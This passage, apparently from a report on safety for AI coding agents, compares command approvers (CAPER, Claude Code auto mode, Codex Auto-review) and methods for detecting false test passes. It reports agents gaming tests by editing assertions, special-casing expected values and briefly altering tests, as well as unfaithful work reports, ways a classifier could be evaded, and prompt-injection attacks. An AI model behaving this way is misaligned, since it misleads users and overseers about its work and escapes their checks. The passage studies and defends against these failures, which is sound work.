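With the network off, a command that needs to download something will fail. Wu and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could allow downloads from approved package sources, because the downloaded files stay in the container and a rollback removes them. For shell scripts that contact other services, Horowitz and Heer propose that the tool pause before the request and have the user type in the reply they expect, so that the rest of the script can run.

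CAPER is slower than running commands directly. The snapshot and tracing add about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, and the approver typically takes another 3.2 seconds. The cost per task rose from 0.6 cents with no approval to 1.9 cents, but it was already 1.7 cents with an approver that had no report. Most of the extra time and money therefore goes to the model that makes the decision rather than to running the command first.

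### How well it works

Wu and colleagues first tested CAPER on SABER, the benchmark of reasonable requests that can lead an agent to do harm. *SABER* divides its 716 tasks into three scenarios. In one, a file or a tool's output contains an attacker's instructions. In another, there is no attacker, but an obvious way to do the job is destructive. In the third, a README file, a code comment or a setting warns that the request is dangerous in that project. The benchmark measures harm by the commands the agent ran and the changes they made, so cautious wording doesn't improve an agent's score.

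SABER doesn't focus on commands that conceal what they do, so the researchers built a second benchmark for that. YoloFS-Ext uses 13 small projects from the tests of YoloFS, the staging file system described earlier. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool for an ordinary job such as deploying the project. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user didn't mention. The researchers hid the harmful code at four levels: in a readable script, behind a Makefile, behind a chain of scripts, and in a compiled program without its source code. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a harmless twin with the same request and command but different tool code, so blocking a twin's command is always a false block.

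The evaluation compared CAPER with six existing systems. CARE applies rules to the command and passes unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models trained to classify text or actions as safe or unsafe. Claude Code's Auto mode uses rules and a classifier. YoloFS lets the agent inspect and undo its own changes. The agent used GLM-5.3-Flash throughout.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
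|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | none possible |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | none possible |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

On YoloFS-Ext, CAPER blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and in only one of the 102 harmless twins. The systems that read text performed as the two Makefiles would suggest. TS-Guard, for instance, blocked 8.8% of both the harmful commands and their harmless twins.

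The systems in the table run in different harnesses, which could account for some of the differences. Running CAPER inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, with the same models for the agent and the approver, gives a closer comparison. On SABER, harm was 10.0% with CAPER and 14.8% with the classifier. On YoloFS-Ext, it was 6.9% with CAPER and 62.7% with the classifier. The gain is much larger on YoloFS-Ext, where the harm is hidden, as one would expect if it comes from observing the effects.

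The table doesn't show that on SABER, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with CAPER (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%). It declined or paused to ask the user more often instead. CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks, and because SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks, nobody knows how many of those blocks were mistakes. The 1.0% false-block rate comes only from YoloFS-Ext, where the harm always falls on a file unrelated to the request. Everyday work probably contains more ambiguous cases.

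### Predicted and observed effects compared

To test whether CAPER's results came from the trial run or from a good approver, Wu and colleagues kept the same approver model and changed only the information it received about YoloFS-Ext commands. In one version, a model predicted a command's effects after reading the command and the files it refers to. This model could follow references through up to three levels of files, but it couldn't read compiled programs.

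| What the approver receives | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions helped the approver stop harmful commands. Four tasks were harmed when it used predictions and eight when it used observations, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the approver wrongly blocked 63 harmless twins when it used predictions and only one when it used observations. If 10 of every 1,000 such commands were harmful, it would wrongly block about 610 of the harmless ones using predictions and about 10 using observations.

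The approver blocked every harmless twin that was a compiled program, because the predicting model couldn't read compiled code. Even when the harmless tool was a short readable script, the approver blocked 46.2% of the twins. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. This makes sense because a prediction that nothing bad will happen can always be wrong, which gives an approver instructed to be careful a reason to refuse. With a better predictor, the approver might allow more harmless twins, at least for readable code, but the experiment tried only one predictor.

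When the report left out the changed lines, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, entirely because of files that the tool overwrote. A list of changed files makes deletions obvious but shows an overwritten file only as a change in size.

More context did not always help. An approver that received the command and its observed effects, but not the request or the conversation, left harm in only 1.0% of the tasks and blocked no twins. This probably reflects the benchmark, because if the damage is never related to the request, the approver can recognize it without knowing the request. In the invented project, the user did ask for files in `out` to be deleted, so an approver without the request couldn't tell whether deleting the old pages was intended or a mistake.

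The approver must also be capable of using the evidence well. When the researchers used a weaker model as the approver, showing it observed effects cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of tasks ending in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. With a report of the effects, the weaker model apparently allowed more commands, including some it should have blocked.

### When the agent judges its own command

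YoloFS also reports observed effects, but to the agent that ran the command. Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would use this information to correct itself. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage, and ran them with Claude Code using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had YoloFS's lists of changed files and its snapshots, but was not told to look for damage.

The agent undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one, a tool for checking code style deleted two files. The agent reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool" and went back to the snapshot. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the tasks. In the remaining task, it disassembled the compiled program before running it and asked the user what to do.

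In the remaining three tasks, the agent noticed the changes and accepted them as normal. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of deploying. An installation script replaced the project's settings with default ones, and the agent judged the new contents safe. In the third task, a tool that was supposed to fix configuration files reset them instead. In each case, the damage resembled something the tool might reasonably do. YoloFS had staged the changes, so the real files were still intact and the user could reject the changes.

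Wu and colleagues' larger test had similar results. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks (65%), compared with 73% of the original 11. Only 3 of those 66 tasks ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which the agent undid nothing. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, as the table shows, about four and a half times CAPER's rate.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS. Wu and colleagues counted the staged files as the agent left them, before the user review that YoloFS relies on. They also reproduced only the part of YoloFS that the agent uses, without the rules that make it ask the user before opening protected files. The 35.3% therefore measures how often the agent would hand over damaged files for review, and the user might still catch the damage.

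Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent must judge a command before its effects are committed. Timing clearly affects whether the agent completes its task. With CAPER, the agent safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 22.5% with YoloFS. In one of them, a compiled deployment tool overwrote a source file. CAPER blocked it and explained why, and the agent then copied the files itself. Explaining a block seems to help the agent find another way to do the task.

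The evidence that the judge has to be a different model is weaker. CAPER's approver was GPT-5.6 Luna, while the agent that judged its own work in the YoloFS test was GLM-5.3-Flash, so the two judges may also differ in ability. The weaker approver in the earlier experiment was separate from the agent and was given the observed effects, but harm still remained in 33.3% of the tasks, almost the same share as when the agent judged itself. The judge's ability may matter as much as its independence. Using GLM-5.3-Flash as both the agent and the approver, in separate conversations, would help show whether the judge needs to be a different model.

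### What a single run can miss

An effects report describes a single run. A tool whose behavior depends on the date, a random number or the machine may cause harm later even if it caused none during the check. This matters most for commands that leave behind something that will run again, such as a build script. CAPER keeps the result of the run it observed, so the command itself can't change its behavior between the check and the commit.

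An attacker who knew about the check could try to evade it. Malicious code could detect the sandbox and wait, spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless, or print text to mislead the approver. Wu and colleagues list these possibilities, but neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER. The low rates of harm therefore apply to mistakes and to traps set without knowledge of the defense.

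The projects were also very small. Zhong and colleagues deliberately kept the code in their 11 tasks to between 10 and 41 lines so that the agent could investigate it more easily. YoloFS-Ext reuses those projects and two others from the same collection. In a project that size, one deleted file stands out in the report. A real build can change thousands of files, and CAPER's report is limited to 8 KB. When there is too much to list, the report groups files by folder and then gives only counts. If `make clean` deleted 214 files in `out`, the count would be accurate, but the approver couldn't see that one of them was `notes.md`.

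## Letting an automated reviewer stand in for the user's approval

An automated approver should make better decisions than the user it replaces, though it can be useful without being perfect. Doing better may not be hard, since users' approval decisions contributed to the file misuse in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the command (a few reports involved both).

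### How people answer permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do say no when asked about the work itself. Plans may also give them more to disagree with.

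Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Many of the rules cover every Python or Node command, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had also allowed every Python command.

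### A test of people against a classifier

Anthropic also tested how well people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

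The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic gives the number of cases in which only one of the two blocked the command, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

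Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. For commands like these, keeping every approval prompt as a second check would add very little.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers let more than four in five dangerous commands through even early on. Some may not have read the command, and others may have read it without understanding it. Showing fewer prompts would mostly help those who didn't read it.

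The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. A developer protecting a production database might check commands much more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands in the study. That omission matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

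Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been working on different things.

### What auto mode reviews

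Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three groups of actions. Claude Code always allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and commands that the user's narrow rules permit. It suspends broad rules, such as one that allows all Python commands. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to the classifier.

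The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer without reasoning and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "block", the second stage receives the same input, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only occasionally.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action. It also removes tool output, which may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate filter scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the tool output, the classifier did worse at catching an agent that had exceeded the user's request.

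In the invented project, the classifier would receive the agent's edit to the Makefile, so it could infer that `make clean` deletes `out`. Its input would not show that `out` contains `notes.md`, even if the agent had just listed the folder. Since the user asked for the old pages to be removed, the classifier would probably allow the command. Wu and colleagues' CAPER, whose approver does receive the observed effects, resulted in less harm than auto mode in the tests described earlier.

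When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. Claude therefore usually needs one retry after a false block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

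| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes but also the least certain. It corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

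In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR" (pull request), for example, doesn't authorize a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

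By August, Anthropic had newer figures. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked it with synthetic cases. The classifier's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. These figures come from different test sets, so they don't show that the 17% has fallen.

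Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether malicious text in web pages and other content could take over the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate was only 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks by themselves, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

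### Reviewing only at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI released a different design, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but not use the network. If an action needs to cross that boundary, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

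| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted the user. Auto-review reduced these interruptions to three, in line with the researchers' overall estimate of about 200 times fewer stops. The sandbox matters at least as much, because it let about 93% of the actions run without anyone's approval.

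Auto-review approved 99.1% of a separate sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks what users would allow, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since users approve some commands they shouldn't. On synthetic tests of dangerous actions, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which the agent was overeager and 99.3% of those in which an attacker's text had misled the agent into running code, leaking secrets or uploading data. It denied 90.2% when the attack tests also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review judged most of the cases it missed not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. On a harder monitoring benchmark, it caught 96.1%.

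The two products differ in what they review and what the reviewer knows. The right-hand column draws on OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reads, edits inside the project, commands under narrow rules | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and tool outputs |
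| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| `make clean` in the invented project | Goes to the classifier | Runs without review |

The Codex reviewer can also look up missing facts, although it rarely does. It could list the contents of `out` and find the notes. But `make clean` changes only the project folder, where Codex is allowed to write, so the command never reaches the reviewer and, without staging, would delete the notes.

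If the user disagrees with a denial, Codex lets them approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### A stress test of ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that were easy to take too far. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where jobs with similar names belong to other people. For each of 128 such requests, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

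| Actions | Number | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Sent to the classifier | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped it | 93 | 100% | 0% |

More than a third of the actions (36.8%) never reached the classifier. In these tests, files inside the project folder recorded which jobs were running or which data was stored. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited those files directly, and auto mode treated this like any other edit to source code. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the check.

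Anthropic's classifier skips such edits because users can review them through version control, but that reason is much weaker when a file controls a running system. Having the classifier review them would not solve the whole problem, since it had examined 64 of the 115 unauthorized actions that went through. To know who owns a job, the classifier would need to see the result of the agent's query, and the design withholds tool output from it.

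Ji and colleagues say their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They used one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with simulated tools, and tested auto mode as it was in April 2026. Another model judged each action, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. The study is strong evidence that auto mode has a gap in coverage, but it can't reliably show how often auto mode fails in everyday work.

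### Whether a classifier can be a security boundary

A more basic objection is that a classifier may not give the same answer every time. For this reason, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is unconvinced by AI-based protection against malicious instructions and would rather run agents in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to limit access to files and network connections.

The objection is stronger for attacks than for accidents. A reviewer that catches 93% of an agent's occasional honest mistakes prevents most of the damage. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently has a 7% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 77%. A limit on denials protects a single session, but an attacker who plants the same text on a public web page may reach many users.

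The developers largely agree. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* discusses a later outside report, to which Anthropic replied that the mode is a best-effort classifier and that the real boundary is system isolation combined with network control. OpenAI's documentation says that Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee". Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it and that it isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

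The remaining disagreement is mostly about defaults. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* treats a sandbox as an optional extra layer for auto mode, whereas Codex starts with the sandbox and uses the reviewer for exceptions. Starting with the sandbox seems better against attackers, because if the reviewer wrongly approves a request, it exposes only what that request asked for. In its own deployment, OpenAI (2026) also restricts which websites Codex can reach and logs its actions for the security team.

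Willison's comment on the August study has the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation of the protection against attacks.

### Asking fewer questions

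A harness can also reduce the number of decisions anyone has to make. In the test of 112 routine file tasks described earlier, YoloFS cut Claude Code's interactions with the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where plain Claude Code asked 0.8 times per task and YoloFS never asked. YoloFS could let those changes go ahead because it staged them. For files outside the project, the difference was much smaller, with 0.9 interactions per task for YoloFS and 1.1 for plain Claude Code.

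Codex also averaged 0.4, but it often had to run a command twice, first inside the sandbox and then outside it with permission. Its prompts were harder to read than YoloFS's because it wrapped simple edits in commands of up to 330 characters.

Each task was a single operation, and the test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so a long session with a cautious user would involve more questions. The count also leaves out the user's final review of the staged changes, and YoloFS reduces interruptions partly by moving decisions to that review.

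### When there is too much code to review

The same pressure affects code review, the approval a change needs before it joins a shared project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and it met that goal in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

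| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks a lot like approval fatigue, although some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to comment on.

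The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a team may never revert a bug it hasn't noticed, and reverts don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also gave developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new repositories, so results may differ at other companies.

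Open repositories show a milder version of the trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run AI projects. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, much as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with AI involvement was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. However, reviewers left only about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024.

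Automated review may not ease the load on the people who still review code. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. This may be because the teams with the heaviest load were the most likely to adopt it.

### The decisions that stay with the user

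An automated reviewer compares an action with what the user asked for, so the user still has to set the goal. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't count as permission for a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. Reviewing the plan is also worth the user's time, because there is only one plan, it comes before any changes, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans more critically than commands.

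Users must also decide which actions should never be left to the reviewer. Telling Claude "don't push until I review" works only as long as the message remains in the conversation, and Claude Code may drop it when it condenses a long session. A written rule lasts:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

With this setting, Claude Code asks the user before running any command that starts with `git push`, even in auto mode. Like other pattern rules, it wouldn't match a script that pushes for the agent. But it protects the user from changes in the defaults. Auto mode once limited which branches Claude could push to without asking, but since version 2.1.211 it has allowed ordinary pushes to almost any branch of the current repository.

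*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes exceptions that some of Anthropic's customers make to automatic approval. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro checks Claude's reviews of pull requests before they go out. One at the payroll company Gusto approves each step by hand when working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, but their exceptions make sense because they cover actions that are hard to undo or that other people will see, and such actions are rare enough for someone to check each one.

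The user also makes the final decision to accept the work. He et al. recommend that organizations decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read. A user working alone can do the same with staged changes, for example by accepting edits to generated pages without reading them but always checking the list of deleted files, which in the invented project would include `out/notes.md`.

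## Detecting a pass that does not mean the task is done

A user who doesn't read every change relies on signals such as "all tests pass". Apart from a misreading that the code and its tests share, there are three common reasons why that signal can be wrong:

| Cause | Example in the invented project | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are too weak | None of the fourteen tests covers `make clean` | The tests still pass after someone undoes the change |
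| The agent changed the tests or wrote code to fit them | The agent deletes an assertion about a page exactly 30 days old | The original tests fail, or a new input gives a wrong result |
| The agent reported a check it didn't run | The agent edits the code one last time and writes "all tests pass" | The harness's log has no test run after that edit |

### Tests that are too weak

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models descriptions of 212 real changes to eight open-source C projects and asked them to write the code. The changes were small, typically 4 lines for a bug fix and 15 for a new function. Each model had one attempt per change and couldn't run anything. GPT-4o's code passed the project's tests in 124 of the 143 cases where the researchers could run them. But two of the researchers inspected all 212 of its changes by hand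 and judged only 69 correct.

The two totals differ because some of the code didn't compile and some versions had no usable tests. The results for FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video toolkit, are easier to compare. GPT-4o's changes passed the tests in all 56 cases the researchers could run, but only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg changes were correct. So at least 46 of the 56 changes that passed were incorrect.

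Many of the original changes came without a new test, so the suite checked only what the program already did. In 15 of the 212 cases, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, and unchanged code passes every test it passed before. Current agents use much stronger models than these three and would probably get more of these changes right, but the suites would be no better at catching the remaining mistakes.

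SWE-bench Verified avoids this gap. According to Epoch AI, a research group, its grader runs tests that failed before the real fix and should pass after it, along with tests that should keep passing. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 agent-written patches, 265 of which had passed the grader. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

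The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' passing patches.

Not all of these were false passes. Some patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem, but others were just verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests don't usually check. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a patch can pass tests without being ready to merge than of how often this happens today.

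### Breaking the code on purpose

Introducing a fault can show whether the tests would detect it. The simplest way is to undo the agent's change and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, as they would in the invented project, they don't provide evidence that the change works. This takes one extra test run and would have exposed many of the false passes in FFmpeg.

A more thorough version, mutation testing, makes many small changes to the code and runs the tests after each. Replacing `>` with `<` in `stale_pages` makes `test_old_page` fail, as it should. If every test had still passed, the agent would know that it needed another test. With a two-minute test suite, 200 changes take almost seven hours. A harness can reduce this time by changing only the lines that the agent edited. Some changes do not affect what the program does, so no test can catch them, and someone may waste time looking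 for one.

Mutation testing can't show whether a test's expected values are right. `test_boundary` expects the wrong value, so it fails when the tool replaces `>` with `>=`. The tool then counts the replacement as a caught fault, even though it corrects the function.

### Changed tests and special cases

When a user tells an agent to make the tests pass, or training has rewarded it for passing them, the agent can succeed by correcting the code or by getting wrong code to pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways of getting wrong code to pass. In test-oracle tampering, the agent changes whatever decides if the code is correct, such as an assertion or a file of expected outputs. In visible-test overfitting, it leaves the tests alone and writes code that works only for the cases they check.

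Suppose the user adds the one-line test for a page that is exactly 30 days old. This version of the function passes it:

```python
def stale_pages(ages, limit):
    if ages == {"c.html": 30}:
        return ["c.html"]
    return [page for page, days in ages.items() if days > limit]
```

The function still leaves out every other page that is exactly 30 days old.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents pass tests without doing the task described, by giving them tasks they couldn't complete honestly. The researchers had a model alter tests from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that still passed with the real fix or with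 no fix.

Agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. The rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench's short problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off version.

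In the one-off version, an agent might think that a precise test reflects the user's wishes better than the description does. That reasoning can't excuse a pass in the conflicting version, because no honest solution can meet both demands. Everyday tests are rarely impossible to pass, so these rates measure how agents behave when they can't succeed, not how often they cheat in ordinary work.

Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as counting the calls to a function and returning a different result on the second call. In one case, GPT-5 replaced an error code with an object that counts as equal to any text, so it matched two contradictory expected values.

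Newer models still cheat, at very different rates. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested three of them on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. None passed a conflicting task, and every pass relied on code fitted to the wrong assertion. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible coding problems. The studies used different tests and instructions, so the figures don't show a trend.

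### Telling the agent not to cheat

A harness can't wait for repeated failures as a warning sign. In 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh studied, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before running any test. Any warning has to be in the instructions from the start. Ghosh tried adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions on 60 one-off tasks:

| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
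|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

With each sentence, Sonnet still solved 28 or 29 of 30 unaltered tasks, compared with 29 without any of them. The most effective sentence doesn't mention an observer, so the prospect of detection probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Telling Sonnet that a special case was unwelcome may have been enough. Ghosh tested these sentences on only one model, but adding them takes almost no effort.

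Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also let agents that found an error in the task end the run by submitting a phrase asking for human help. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option takes some of the user's time and slightly lowers performance on ordinary tasks.

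### Protecting the tests

Instructions can fail, so a harness can also limit what the agent does with the tests. Making them read-only stops the agent from editing them but still lets it learn from failures. In *ImpossibleBench*, this worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. It doesn't stop the agent from writing special cases to pass the tests, because the agent can still read the expected values. It also prevents the agent from updating an old test when the user asks for new behavior that makes the test wrong.

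Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent most of the tests and hold a few back. For `stale_pages`, a hidden test with another 30-day-old page would expose the special case. Someone has to write that test, and it stops being hidden once the agent gets a message describing the failure.

Comparing the test folder before and after the work takes almost no effort, but by itself it raises too many false alarms. In the experiments for *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected, since the tasks asked for new tests. The study therefore checked more narrowly for assertions removed from existing files, markers that skip a test, and code that passes the agent's version of the tests but fails the original ones. The agents added no skip markers, and none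 of their code passed only their own version of the tests.

Comparing files at the end of a run can also miss a temporary change. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet edited an impossible assertion so that it would pass, ran the tests and then restored the file. Only the log of its actions recorded the edit. Such an edit may be an innocent experiment, but a test result obtained while it is in place doesn't show whether the code passes the real tests. A staging layer that takes a snapshot after every command would also record the edit.

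A second model can also check for cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. Opus 4 accepted one agent's explanation that its code preserved "backward compatibility", although the code did the opposite of what the task required. In Ghosh's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. But each task involved a single function, so the result may not hold for large projects.

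### Reports that the log does not support

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the agents' logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.2%). A report can get one detail wrong about work that succeeded, so this figure does not measure how many tasks failed.

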